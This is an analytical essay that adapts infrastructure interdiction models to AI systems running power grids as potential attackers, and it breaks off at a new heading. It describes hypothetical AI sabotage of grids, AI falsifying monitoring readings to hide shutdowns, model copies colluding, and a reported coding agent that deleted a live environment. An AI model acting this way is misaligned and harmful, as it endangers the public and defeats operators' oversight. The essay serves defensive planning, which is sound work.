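# Infrastructure attack models when the attacker is the AI system running the network

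## What attacker-defender models assume, and which assumptions AI-run infrastructure breaks

An attacker-defender model, or interdiction model, calculates the worst damage that an adversary with limited means can do to a network, assuming the network's operator then makes the best use of what is left. The idea goes back to a 1955 study of how to cut the Russian railways that would have carried supplies into eastern Europe in a war with the West (Alderson, Brown and colleagues, 2011, *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*). Researchers later used the same mathematics to look for weak points in their own countries' power grids, pipelines and roads, and the terrorist attacks of the early 2000s gave that work much of its urgency.

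Standard models assume that the attacker comes from outside. Suppose instead that the attackers are the AI systems that run the grid. These systems dispatch the power stations (decide how much each one generates), monitor measurements, raise alarms, and switch lines in and out of service. If they turned against the company that installed them, what is the worst they could do, and what should the company have protected beforehand?

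Grids do not work this way today. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI for jobs such as forecasting demand and ranking maintenance work. California's grid operator has gone further. According to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account from the company that built the system, a team of AI agents goes through more than 500 outage requests a night, but human reviewers make the final decisions.

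An embedded attacker is an adversary that already operates part of a system through access its owners gave it. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case, "institutional compromise", in which an AI agent that an institution has legitimately deployed pursues its task beyond the limits its operators intended. They judge that current AI systems already have the capabilities this would require.

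### Building the model

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), operations researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, set out the standard version in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*. They begin with no attacker at all. An operator runs the system as cheaply as possible:

`min_{y ∈ Y} cy`

Here y is the list of operating decisions, c is the list of what each decision costs, and Y is the set of decisions that the equipment and the physics allow. For a grid, y covers the output of each generator and the flow on each line. Decisions in Y must, among other things, balance the power entering and leaving each junction and keep the flow on each line within its capacity. The operator may also leave some customers without power, which keeps the problem solvable after any attack. The unserved demand, in megawatts, is called the load shed, and each megawatt-hour of it carries a high cost, $1,000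 in the paper's grid example.

(Brown and colleagues concede that "defender" is a misnomer for this player, who takes no defensive action and simply runs the system. "Operator" is the better word, and it matters more than usual when the operator is the suspect.)

Next comes the attacker. For each asset k, such as a power line, x_k equals 1 if the attacker hits it and 0 if not. A line under attack loses all its capacity, so the operator's options shrink from Y to a smaller set, Y(x). The attacker picks the plan x that makes even the operator's best remaining option as expensive as possible:

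`max_{x ∈ X} min_{y ∈ Y(x)} cy`

The attacker moves first and the operator responds, an order of play that game theorists call a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game.

The set X holds whatever limits the attacker faces. In the simplest case, intelligence reports indicate that terrorists can form at most T squads, and each squad can take out one asset:

`Σ x_k ≤ T`

This is the attack budget: a cap on how much the attacker can do, usually a maximum number of assets.

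In an invented example, a town needs 100 megawatts and draws them from three power stations, each on its own line. The lines can carry 60, 50 and 40 megawatts, and each station can generate enough to fill its line. On an ordinary day the stations send 50, 30 and 20. With one squad, the attacker does best to cut the largest line. The town loses 50 megawatts, and the operator turns the other two stations up to 50 and 40 and sheds the remaining 10 megawatts of load. With two squads the load shed is 60 megawatts, and with three it is all 100.

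On a real network, nobody can find the worst attack by inspection, and there are soon too many combinations to try them all. Brown and colleagues use a standard shortcut. For any fixed attack, the operator's problem is a linear program, a type of optimisation that computers solve fast. Every such minimisation has a dual, a maximisation with the same answer. Brown and colleagues represent each attack as a prohibitive penalty for using the attacked asset, then replace the operator's minimisation with its dual. The attacker's problem is also a maximisation, so the two merge into one. The shortcut works because the operator wants exactly the opposite of what the attacker wants.

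Modellers have defined the attacker's budget in several ways. In the tutorial *Analyzing the Vulnerability of Critical Infrastructure to Attack and Planning Defenses*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005) assume ten terrorists and set the number needed to attack each kind of target: one for a line, two for a transformer or a bus (a junction where lines, generators and customers meet), and three for a substation. On a section of the US grid with a reference load of 60 gigawatts, the worst plan their software found uses all ten people to hit three substations and one line, causing a peak load shed of 2.8 gigawatts. Sundar, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Credible Interdiction for Transmission Systems*, restrict the attacker either to targets within some distance of a chosen point or to targets that form one linked piece of the network. *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with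 Induced Failures* (2026), which adds the grid's immediate behaviour after the first failures, still describes the standard setting as a plain count, in which the attacker picks k components out of N.

Since the defender rarely knows the attacker's true budget, the 2006 paper recommends solving the model for a range of values, and does so for the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Without protection, two attacks on the two storage sites cut output to zero. If a backbone of critical components is protected, an attacker must destroy at least seven others to bring output below half.

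A defender-attacker-defender model builds protection into the formula, as a stage that comes before the attack:

`min_{w ∈ W} max_{x ∈ X(w)} min_{y ∈ Y(x)} cy`

The variable w_k equals 1 if the defender hardens asset k, which makes it invulnerable in the basic version, and W represents the defender's budget. The defender chooses protections, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack still possible, and the operator then runs the network as well as it can with what remains.

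### The 48-bus test

Brown and colleagues tested the three-stage model on a published test grid from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The grid is hypothetical, with 48 buses and 69 power lines in two similar areas, A and B. The attacker can hit four lines and the defender can protect eight. For simplicity, they assume that only lines can be attacked, demand stays constant, and two lines on the same towers fail together.

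| Defence | Lines protected | Attacker's best reply | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | A18, A21, A23, A26 | $915,023 |
| Best eight lines | A18, A23, A32-1, A33-1, B21, B23, B27, B28 | A11, A12-1, B11, B12-1 | $421,028 |
| First protect the lines hit in the undefended case | A18, A21, A23, A26, A27, A28, B21, B28 | A12-1, B18, B23, B26 | $538,192 |

At $1,000 per megawatt-hour, these costs correspond to roughly 915, 421 and 538 megawatts of load shed. The bottom row shows what a sensible planner might do without the model, which is to find the worst attack, block all of it, and spend what remains as well as possible. This plan costs almost 28 percent more than the best one. The paper suggests that the gap would be wider in practice, because a computer chose the other four lines optimally and a real planner would probably choose them less well.

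The intuitive plan does worse because the damage in the undefended attack evidently comes from losing all four lines together. Once A18 and A23 are protected, the attacker no longer targets A21 and A26, even though both are unprotected. A planner who protects all four therefore wastes two protections and leaves too few for area B, so the attack moves there. Three of its four targets, B18, B23 and B26, have the same numbers as lines the planner protected in area A. The best plan would have protected B23.

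The best set of nine assets to protect may not contain the best set of eight, so protecting assets in ranked order until the money runs out rests on an assumption that can fail. Brown and colleagues give the example of a town that should keep a single bomb-disposal truck in the centre but should put two trucks in two quite different places. *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience* (Tönges, Härtel and Braun, 2025) reports the same effect on a 30-bus grid, where the component most worth protecting on a budget of one can drop out of the best set on a larger budget.

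So the eight lines in the middle row are the best set against four attacks by an adversary who must choose among targets, on a grid whose operator will reroute power competently afterwards. If any of these conditions changes, a different set may be best.

### Three assumptions that an AI attacker strains

The model assumes that attacks are scarce. Each x_k on the left-hand side of the budget constraint uses up a squad, so an attacker who hits one line must leave another alone. An AI system that already switches lines needs no squad to attack them, because opening a breaker to cause harm takes the same command as opening it for maintenance. Attacks on any asset the system can operate with its existing permissions (its access set) therefore use no squads, and the constraint does not limit them. Protection also changes meaning, because setting w_k to 1 might represent a fence or a stronger tower,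 and neither stops a command from the control room's own software. Brown and colleagues do not consider this case, and both conclusions are extensions of their formula.

An incident outside the power sector suggests how easily a system that already has access can do damage. In December 2025, according to Bollinger and colleagues, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix, decided that the most efficient approach was to delete and rebuild the live environment, and caused a 13-hour outage. The agent was not hostile, so the incident is not evidence of how likely an attack is, but it does show an authorised system doing harm that an outsider would have had to break in to do.

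The inner minimisation makes a stronger assumption, that the operator sees the damage and responds in good faith. In the last stage of Alderson and colleagues' model, the operator sees the attacks and chooses the activities that minimise cost. The defender and operator may be separate bodies, but they "share the same goals". Later work keeps the assumption. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Controlled Islanding in the Presence of Adversaries* (2021), about splitting a disturbed grid into self-sufficient pieces, gives the operator "perfect observation over the power system". Karangelos and Wehenkel's *Electric power system security* (2025) deals with hackers who break into substations. It acknowledges that the operator may have to run a compromised grid, but still assumes that the operator responds optimally and with full information. The 2005 tutorial by Brown and colleagues allows for some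 simple kinds of operator inefficiency, but it sets aside more general kinds as hard to justify and does not discuss a hostile operator.

The models are cautious about the attacker and optimistic about the operator. Brown and colleagues assume the attacker knows the system perfectly, soundly reasoning that an attacker who knows less can do no more harm. An error in that assumption makes the model overstate the damage. Overestimating the operator has the opposite effect, because the min selects the least damaging response to each attack and every other response does at least as much damage. With a blind or slow operator, the max-min figure becomes a lower bound on the damage the attacker can cause, although planners had been reading it as an upper bound. In the invented town, an operator who never learns that the largest line is down leaves the other stations at 30 and 20 megawatts, so the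 load shed is 50 megawatts instead of the 10 the model predicts. If the attacker is the operator, it can turn those stations down as well, and the inner min effectively becomes a second max. This too follows from the formula, though Brown and colleagues do not say so.

People in the control room might notice and step in, but how much they could notice is less clear. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical transmission company whose AI assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks procedurally normal. A human operator who is short of time and worn down by alarms may well accept it. Here an outside adversary has corrupted the assistant's sources, but the operator would be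 in much the same position if the assistant itself were the adversary.

The remaining term, T on the right-hand side, is a headcount in these models because a coordinated attack needs people in several places at once. Brown and colleagues defend a low cap by questioning whether terrorists could believably strike "more than 10 electric power substations simultaneously" in one region, and suggest that a limit of ten may be conservative enough. That seems fair for terrorists, who have to recruit squads, equip them and get them into position without attracting attention. But a utility that installs the same AI system at forty substations puts forty instances in position itself, as part of the ordinary rollout. T then depends on how many instances would act together against their operators, which could be one, or all forty if whatever caused one to do so also affected the rest.

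Simultaneity matters because grids already absorb single failures well. Operators check their networks, in some cases thousands of times a day, against the "N−1" standard, which requires the network to meet all demand after losing any one component. Damage tends to come from failures that overlap before anyone has had time to repair or reroute. The invented town falls slightly short of the standard, since losing one line sheds 10 megawatts of load, but losing two sheds 60.

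These assumptions were reasonable for their original purpose. Brown and colleagues come close to describing an embedded attacker once. In their work on supply chains, they learned to treat dissatisfied labour unions as attackers, and they rate the 2002 dispute that closed ports on the US west coast as at least as damaging as the 2001 anthrax attacks, which shut down postal services in the east. Dockworkers already work inside the port, so they don't need squads to reach it, but the paper gives no separate formula for them.

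Little has been written directly about AI systems that attack the networks they run. Thapa and colleagues' survey of 226 sources lists criminals, hacktivists, insiders and states as the adversaries, with AI as their tool, their target or their way in. A modeller can respond in four ways: keep the interdiction model but replace the attacker's budget with its access, treat AI-run nodes as components that may send false information, model a hidden insider constrained by detection and timing, or conclude that worst-case models of embedded AI mislead the planners who use them.

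## First view: keep the interdiction model and replace the attack budget with access

The most conservative response to an AI attacker is to keep the interdiction model and change only the terms that describe the attacker. The model already calculates how much physical damage results from control of equipment, and if a defender's stage is added before the attacker's, it also produces a design.

*A Trilevel Model for Segmentation of the Power Transmission Grid Cyber Network* (Arguello, Johnson and Gearhart, 2021) presents the published model that needs the least rewriting. It deals with network segmentation, which means dividing a control network into separately secured parts so that an intruder in one cannot move freely into the others. Several government agencies recommend segmentation, but their guidance offers general principles and no way to decide where to divide a particular grid's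 control network. Earlier optimisation work on segmentation mostly modelled the computers and left out the grid they control.

### Charging the attacker for each enclave

Arguello and colleagues treat the control network as a tree of enclaves. An enclave is a separately secured segment, and entering one does not by itself give access to the next. The balancing authority, which keeps supply and demand matched across a region, is at the top. Its enclaves communicate with enclaves at the control centres, which communicate with enclaves at the substations. Relays, which can disconnect a line, a generator or a group of customers, are at the bottom. Every enclave below the top has exactly one parent, and every relay belongs to exactly one substation enclave.

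An attacker starts at the top and works down. Each enclave costs one unit of the attack budget, U, and the attacker cannot enter an enclave without first entering its parent. If z_e equals 1 for each enclave e that the attacker enters, the two rules are:

`Σ z_e ≤ U` and `z_child ≤ z_parent`

When the attacker reaches a substation enclave, it opens all the relays there. The grid operator then redispatches, adjusting the output of the remaining working generators to shed as little load as possible.

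An IT administrator moves before either of them and may split a limited number of enclaves while keeping the original chain of command. The result is the familiar min-max-min model, except that splitting enclaves only increases the number an attacker needs, whereas hardening a power line makes it invulnerable. In one illustration, an attacker needs three enclaves to reach both relays at a substation: the balancing authority, the control centre and the substation itself. After the administrator puts the two relays in different substation enclaves, under different control-centre enclaves, the same attack requires five.

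The first test uses a standard 9-bus grid with three generators and 315 megawatts of load, all of it at substations 5, 6 and 8. The grid has one balancing authority and two control centres. One centre runs the three substations with generators, and the other runs the remaining six. The attacker has a budget of five units.

| Extra enclaves | Worst-case load shed |
|---|---|
| None | 315 MW |
| One at a substation | 315 MW |
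| One at a control centre | 315 MW |
| One at each of the three tiers | 315 MW |
| Two at control centres | 225 MW |
| Two at the balancing authority | 190 MW |

Without segmentation, an attacker with a budget of five units can cause a blackout by taking the balancing authority, the second control centre, and the three substations that hold the load. Two extra control-centre enclaves prevent this, because no single control-centre enclave then reaches all the loads or all the generators. In the worst remaining attack, the attacker takes substations 4 and 7, which cuts off the two largest generators. Two extra enclaves at the balancing authority prevent the loss of another 35 megawatts.

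For a larger test, Arguello and colleagues invented a control network for a standard 30-bus grid, with two balancing authorities and three control centres. An attacker with six units can shed 119.2 megawatts, or 63 percent of the load. Adding four well-placed enclaves reduces that to 52.8 megawatts, or 28 percent. Two of the enclaves are at the balancing authorities, one is at a control centre and one is at a substation.

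The best arrangement puts the two substations with the largest loads under the same control-centre enclave. A planner would probably want to separate them, but that would not save them, because six units would still be enough to cover both halves of the balancing authority, both halves of the control centre, and the two substations. It is better to accept the loss of both substations and arrange the rest so that the attacker gains nothing from its leftover units.

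### When the AI already holds the upper tiers

Suppose that AI systems already run the balancing authority and both control centres on the 9-bus grid, and that they act together. Arguello and colleagues did not test this case, so what follows is an inference from their rules. The AI systems do not have to enter enclaves they already run. In the model's notation, z_e is 1 for those enclaves from the start, so they drop out of the budget sum and all five units of the attack budget go to substations.

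With three units, the AI can take substations 5, 6 and 8 and disconnect every customer, so the loss returns to 315 megawatts however the administrator has split the upper tiers. Splitting the substations doesn't help either, because each relay sits in a single enclave and a load loses power if any one of the relays controlling it opens. With two units, the AI could still cause 225 megawatts of load shed, as much as an outsider with five units could cause on the network with two extra control-centre enclaves. If the AI also runs the substations, it needs no units.

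The problem is unlikely to be specific to the nine-bus example, because segmentation reduces losses most in the upper tiers. Johnson, Dey and colleagues (2021), in *A Covering Decomposition Algorithm for Power Grid Cyber-Network Segmentation*, solved nearly the same model on grids of up to 2,000 buses, the largest based on the Texas network. On that grid, four extra enclaves cut the worst loss a nine-enclave attack could cause from 8.1 to 4.7 percent of total load. An extra substation enclave never saved more than 1.4 percent, and in many runs it saved nothing.

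Johnson and colleagues also explain that a unit of budget stands for the time and effort an intruder needs to get into another enclave, and the added risk of being noticed. An AI system that has been logged in since it was installed needs no such time or effort, and takes no such risk, to get into the enclaves it runs. Segmentation can still limit such a system, but only where different systems run the enclaves on either side of a boundary. A firewall between two control centres achieves little if the same AI holds valid credentials on both sides.

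### The extended formula

The three-stage model for an outside attacker was:

`min_{w ∈ W} max_{x ∈ X(w)} min_{y ∈ Y(x)} cy`

Here w stands for the protections, x for the attack and y for the operating decisions. For an embedded attacker, the model becomes:

`min_{a ∈ A} max_{x ∈ X(a), y_AI ∈ Y_AI(a)} min_{y_human ∈ Y(a, x, y_AI)} c(y_AI, y_human)`

This is an extension of the standard model and not a published formula, although parts of it have precedents.

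The attack budget gives way to the AI's access set. Let s_k(a) equal 1 if asset k is in that set. Then for every asset:

`x_k ≤ s_k(a)`

Unlike the old budget, this constraint applies to each asset separately and doesn't limit the total. If the AI might also break into equipment outside its access set, the model keeps a budget T for that equipment alone. The reworked 9-bus case uses both constraints, with everything above the substations exempt from the budget and T equal to 5.

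A utility can also look up an access set, at least in principle, whereas a budget for terrorists or hackers is a guess. The equipment may not obey every command that the permissions allow, however, and the set changes whenever an administrator grants a new permission. Tönges and colleagues note that three-stage models need a new run each time the attack or protection budget changes, and they would also need one each time the access set changes.

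The operating decisions now have two parts. The AI chooses y_AI, the settings of the equipment it runs, and only y_human is still chosen to minimise damage. The split is necessary because an operator can do more with a machine than switch it off, and the other options sometimes cause more damage.

*Security Assessment of Electricity Distribution Networks under DER Node Compromises* (Shelar and Amin, 2016) is the closest precedent. It models an attack on small generators, such as solar installations, that connect to local distribution networks. The operator first secures some of the units. The attacker then sends false settings to up to M of the others, and the operator responds by adjusting the units it still controls and shedding load. The attacker therefore sets a unit's output if the unit is both unsecured and under attack, and the operator sets it otherwise. Under the paper's assumptions,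 the worst setting makes a unit draw as much reactive power as its rating allows. Reactive power is the part of alternating current that does no useful work but affects voltage, so this setting lowers the voltage, whereas a cloud only stops a solar panel from generating.

Shelar and Amin give three reasons for capping the attacker at M units. An attacker may not know how to exploit every make of equipment, operators introduce the equipment and its security gradually, and some owners are more careful than others. All three are reasons why breaking in is hard, so none would limit a system that the owners had deliberately connected to every unit.

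The extended formula should also remain solvable. For any fixed attack, the human operators' problem is still a linear program, and its lowest cost is a convex function of the AI's settings. A convex function over a region with straight edges reaches its maximum at a corner. So if each machine's limits are independent of the others', some worst case has every AI-run machine at its minimum or maximum. A modeller can then represent the AI's choice with yes-or-no variables, as for the lines.

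The human operators must always have a feasible response, or the last stage has no solution. Arguello and colleagues ensure this by letting the operator shed any load and turn any generator down to zero, which they admit is not accurate. Humans cannot turn down a generator that the AI runs, so the extended model also needs a penalized term for surplus power.

In the first stage, the defender now chooses which system runs each asset instead of which assets to harden. For each asset, the assignment a might name one AI system, another AI system or a human crew. Where the old model limited the attacker's squads, this one needs a limit on the set A, because otherwise the safest assignment is to give the AI nothing. A natural limit is the number of assets that the available staff can run by hand.

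### Deciding who runs what

European regulators already face a version of this first-stage decision, though their concern is companies and governments rather than AI. Solar installations connect to the grid through inverters, which many manufacturers can control remotely. Euronews (2025) reported that more than a dozen manufacturers each control well over 3 gigawatts of capacity, and that a targeted compromise of 3 gigawatts could have serious implications for the European grid. SolarPower Europe's *New report*, the trade body's announcement of the analysis behind those figures, recommends limiting remote control of the EU's solar systems from outside the EU. The European Commission has since gone ahead with a phase-out of Chinese inverters despite calls for delay, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026).

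*Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (Kuroptev, Steinke and Karangelos, 2026) works out such a choice in detail for Germany's public car chargers. Each charging company runs its own set of chargers, and whoever controls the company's systems can start or stop charging, or draw power back out of the cars. The 20 largest companies hold 58 percent of the 6.6 gigawatts of charging capacity. The grid can safely tolerate one overloaded line or transformer. In a reconstruction of the German transmission grid, an attacker who controls two of these companies can overload between two and four, depending on demand and weather, and an attacker who controls ten can overload between six and twelve.

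Their remedy is to split each company's control system into segments. With 86 segments, each controlling no more than 50 megawatts, an attacker who holds ten of them can cause at most one overload in the most stressed scenario. A more careful search for where to split achieves the same result with 70 segments.

Grouping chargers by location worked badly because the worst attacks raise charging at some places and cut it at others nearby, and a regional segment gives one AI system control of both. Dividing the work by region, though the obvious choice, may therefore be the wrong one for attacks like these. A utility that plans to give each region its own AI system might want to check whether its grid has the same weakness.

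All this depends on the segments having no vulnerabilities in common, a condition that Kuroptev and colleagues state briefly. They let their attacker control ten of the 20 companies partly because a few vendors may supply the main components to all of them. The condition is even less likely to hold if copies of a single AI model run the segments. An attacker with ten segments of at most 50 megawatts each controls no more than 500 megawatts, but if one model runs all 86 segments and its copies act together, the segmentation offers no protection.

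### Reserves for when cyber measures fail

The planner can also use tools other than assignment. In Karangelos and Wehenkel's model, it can buy both updated firewall rules for substations and reserve capacity, meaning generators that hold back some output for emergencies. The planner doesn't know whether it will face a "basic" attacker, which updated firewalls stop, or an "advanced" one, which they don't. Either attacker can enter two substations and disconnect the lines and generators there.

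The test case is a 24-bus grid with a 1 percent chance of attack, and every cost is a share of the normal cost of running the generators. If the planner faces only the basic attacker, it can remove the threat entirely by updating the firewalls at 22 substations, which costs 0.29 percent. Firewalls are a waste of money if it faces only the advanced attacker. The planner then spends an extra 17 percent on reserves and on running the generators differently, and still faces an expected loss of 83 percent. Since the chance of attack is only 1 percent, an actual attack would cost about 83 times the normal running cost.

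When the two attackers are equally likely, the best plan combines 21 firewalls with about 7 percent extra for generation and reserves. The reserves also reduce the damage from attacks by the basic attacker, so one substation can go without a firewall update. On a 118-bus grid where the planner can afford only three updates, accounting for the advanced attacker changes which three substations should get them.

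An embedded AI resembles the advanced attacker, since a firewall would normally let through commands from an authorised system. That makes a good case for physical reserves, with two qualifications that Karangelos and Wehenkel's work does not cover. Their advanced attacker is limited to two substations, and one with access to more would presumably require larger reserves or defeat them altogether. The reserves would also have to be on generators that the AI does not run, because in the extended model reserve capacity on a generator whose output the attacker sets is as useless as capacity on a disconnected generator is in the published model.

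The mixture depends on the probabilities of the two attackers, which Karangelos and Wehenkel say they chose arbitrarily. They suggest that real grid operators could get estimates from threat intelligence agencies. There is no obvious source for a comparable estimate of the probability of an AI system attacking its operator's network.

### Does an unlimited attacker make the answer trivial?

The obvious objection to this view is that interdiction is only interesting with a budget. Without one, the attacker attacks everything and all the load is lost, which can be worked out without an optimisation. The reworked 9-bus case looks like an example.

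But an attacker with unlimited attacks can hit everything in its access set, which may not include the whole grid. For example, the invented town from the previous section needs 100 megawatts, and its three stations can deliver 60, 50 and 40. Suppose the AI shuts down every station it runs, and human crews turn the others up as far as they can.

| Stations the AI runs | Capacity left with human crews | Load shed |
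|---|---|---|
| 40 | 110 MW | 0 MW |
| 50 | 100 MW | 0 MW |
| 60 | 90 MW | 10 MW |
| 50 and 40 | 60 MW | 40 MW |
| 60 and 40 | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| 60 and 50 | 40 MW | 60 MW |
| All three | 0 MW | 100 MW |

The attacker has no budget in any row, yet the worst case ranges from no lost load to a total blackout. With enough staff for one station, the town should staff the largest and accept a possible loss of 40 megawatts. With enough for two, it should staff the largest and either of the others, and the AI can then run the remaining station without putting any load at risk. Three stations can be worked out by hand, but on a real grid the combinations multiply as they do for line attacks, and finding a good assignment again requires an optimiser.

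So the objection fails in general but holds in some cases. Central dispatch is a difficult case because its purpose is to have one system set all the generators. If a utility gives that job to a single AI and keeps no independent way to override it, the model may predict total loss for every assignment the utility would seriously consider. The model would still be correct, and the utility would learn something useful about central dispatch, but it could not use the model to rank its options.

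Some other limit would then have to replace the budget. For outside attackers, Arguello and colleagues suggest that an administrator could estimate how many enclaves are likely to be compromised before the network's intrusion-detection systems raise an alert, and use that number as U. This suggestion does not carry over as it stands to an embedded AI, because the AI's authorized presence on the network sets off no intrusion alert. Any alarm would have to respond to what the AI does, so the model would have to include detection and timing.

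The extended formula also keeps the original's generous assumption that the human crews choose y_human after seeing both x and y_AI, so they know which machines are being used against them and what those machines are doing. Shelar and Amin make the same assumption, and suggest that abnormal output would reveal a compromised unit. That may be reasonable when the meters are accurate, but an AI that also runs the monitoring could report normal output from a station it has shut down.

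## Second view: treat AI-run nodes as components that may lie, and design for a tolerable share

Researchers in distributed computing and secure control have studied false reports from a system's own components for decades. They assume that some number of components are already hostile and may do anything, then calculate how many the system can tolerate before it fails. They don't estimate the resources an attack would require.

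This approach suits an embedded attacker because the calculation doesn't depend on how a component became hostile. The classic results carry over with little change, although none was written with AI in mind.

### Three generals and one traitor

The best-known result comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). A commanding general sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent. Engineers now use the term Byzantine fault for a failure in which a component may behave in any way, including sending different false messages to different recipients.

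Three generals cannot cope with even one traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying about a loyal commander or the commander is a traitor who sent two different orders. He must obey if the commander is loyal, so he has to obey in both cases. For the same reason, Lieutenant 2 must obey whatever order the commander gives him. A treacherous commander can therefore send one lieutenant to attack and make the other retreat.

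Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what the commander told them, and each goes with the majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and make the same decision.

With f traitors, the group needs at least 3f + 1 generals. The proof reduces this to the case of three generals with one traitor. If some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could use it by each acting out the parts of f imaginary ones. A single real traitor would corrupt at most f parts, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues show that even rough agreement, such as agreeing on a time of attack to within ten minutes, takes just as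 many generals.

All this assumes unsigned messages, which let a traitor misreport what others told him. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, Lieutenant 2 cannot invent a retreat order from a loyal commander, and a disloyal commander who signs contradictory orders is exposed by them. The loyal generals can then agree on an order however many traitors there are. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, the earlier paper by Pease, Shostak and Lamport that introduced the problem, puts the requirement with signatures at 2f + 1 processors, which is also the number at which f + 1 honest processors can outvote f hostile ones.

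Signatures help less when the suspect is the authorised operator. They prove which substation sent a reading and that nobody altered it on the way. But an AI system that runs the substation may well hold the substation's signing key, and can then put a valid signature on a false reading.

### Two explanations for the same readings

A control centre uses state estimation to infer the condition of the grid from sensor measurements. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) worked out in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* how many hostile sensors this kind of calculation can tolerate, which is always less than half of the total.

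For example, suppose two of the four meters on a power line read 50 megawatts and the other two read zero. If any two of them might be hostile, both answers fit the evidence equally well and no computation can show which is right, but a fifth meter would break the tie.

Fawzi and colleagues' general model has two equations:

`x(t+1) = A x(t)` and `y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)`

Here x is the state of the system, A describes how it changes from one moment to the next, and C describes which sensors respond to which parts of it. The readings are y. The term e holds the falsifications, which are zero for an honest sensor and can be anything for a hostile one. A control centre with T rounds of readings can recover the state despite any q hostile sensors exactly when, for every z other than zero:

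`|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q`

The vector z is the difference between two states the system might be in, and the left-hand side counts the sensors whose readings would ever differ between them. If only 2q sensors would differ, an attacker who controls q of them can make those q read as they would in the second state. The control centre then receives the same readings as it would if the second state were true and the attacker controlled the other q.

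The theorem assumes a linear system, known equations, no measurement noise, and a hostile set that doesn't change. Real grids are noisy and only roughly linear, so small falsifications could pass for noise, and the practical limit is probably lower. The fixed hostile set is a more realistic assumption, because an embedded AI keeps the access it has. Fawzi and colleagues justify it differently, by the time an intruder needs to capture another sensor. The theorem also covers an AI that behaves honestly for months, because it allows e to be zero.

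Half is a ceiling, and a real layout can fall well short of it. Take the invented town again, with one meter on each of its three lines and a fourth where the power enters the town. On an ordinary day they read 50, 30, 20 and 100 megawatts. Now the AI shuts down the largest station but keeps reporting 50, so the readings become 50, 30, 20 and 50. The figures no longer add up, and the control room knows that something is wrong. But it can't tell from the meters whether the station is down or the town's meter is faulty, since only those two meters respond to that station's output. (Customers sitting in the dark would settle the question. In effect they are one more meter, and the AI doesn't run it.)

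Adding a second, independent meter to each line would raise the count from two to three, which is enough to identify one hostile meter. This design needs seven meters, while a seven-meter system at the ceiling would tolerate three hostile ones.

Measurements over time can help, because a change in one place may later show up on sensors elsewhere. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems, in the mathematical sense, reach the ceiling after as many rounds of readings as the state has variables, and further rounds add nothing. Calculating a particular system's tolerance is hard, however, and the obvious method may have to check every possible subset of sensors. A cleverer controller cannot raise that tolerance, because if any controller can stabilise the system using the corrupted readings, those readings also contain enough information to recover the state.

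### Networks without a control centre

Some control schemes have no central controller. Each node exchanges values with its neighbours until they all settle on a common answer, and the result depends heavily on how the nodes are connected.

Sundaram and Hadjicostis (2008), in *Distributed Function Calculation via Linear Iterations in the Presence of Malicious Agents*, studied networks in which every node repeatedly takes a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours'. If the network's connectivity (the smallest number of nodes whose removal would split it) is 2f or less, f hostile nodes can conspire to stop some honest node from calculating the right result, whatever weights the designer chose. The fuller journal version, *Distributed function calculation via linear iterative strategies* (2011), adds that a node can calculate any function of all the values, despite f hostile nodes,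 if it has at least 2f + 1 separate paths from every node that isn't its neighbour. The reason is much the same as with the meters. Because the paths are separate, f hostile nodes can sit on at most f of them, which is half of 2f but less than half of 2f + 1.

These methods need nodes that know something about the whole network. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studies a simpler rule that needs only local information. Each node discards up to F of its neighbours' values above its own, starting with the highest, and up to F below its own, starting with the lowest, then averages the rest with its own value. Without the discarding, a single node that never changes its value can pull the entire network to that value.

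Under the simpler rule, having many paths between nodes no longer guarantees agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight nodes in two groups of four. Every node is linked to all of its own group and to two nodes in the other, so the connectivity is five, enough for two hostile nodes under the 2f + 1 rule. If F is 2 and the groups start at different values, with every node in a group sharing the same value, each node sees two outlying values, both from the other group, and discards them. The groups never agree, even though no node is hostile.

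A better measure is what LeBlanc and colleagues call robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside that group. If each honest node may have up to F hostile neighbours, and hostile nodes must send the same message to all their neighbours, (2F + 1)-robustness is enough for agreement. This requires every node to have at least 2F + 1 neighbours. When every node is linked to every other, and F is the total number of hostile nodes, their conditions reduce to the familiar requirement of 2F + 1 nodes if hostile nodes must send everyone the same message, and 3F + 1 if they can send different messages to different neighbours.

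The rule gets the honest nodes to agree on a value within the range they started with, but a hostile node can still choose which value. In a simulation with 14 nodes, one hostile node could have brought the rest to any value in that range by keeping its own value fixed there. This hardly matters if the honest nodes start close together. But generators negotiating how much each should produce might start far apart, and an attacker could then shift the result a long way.

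### Counting models instead of machines

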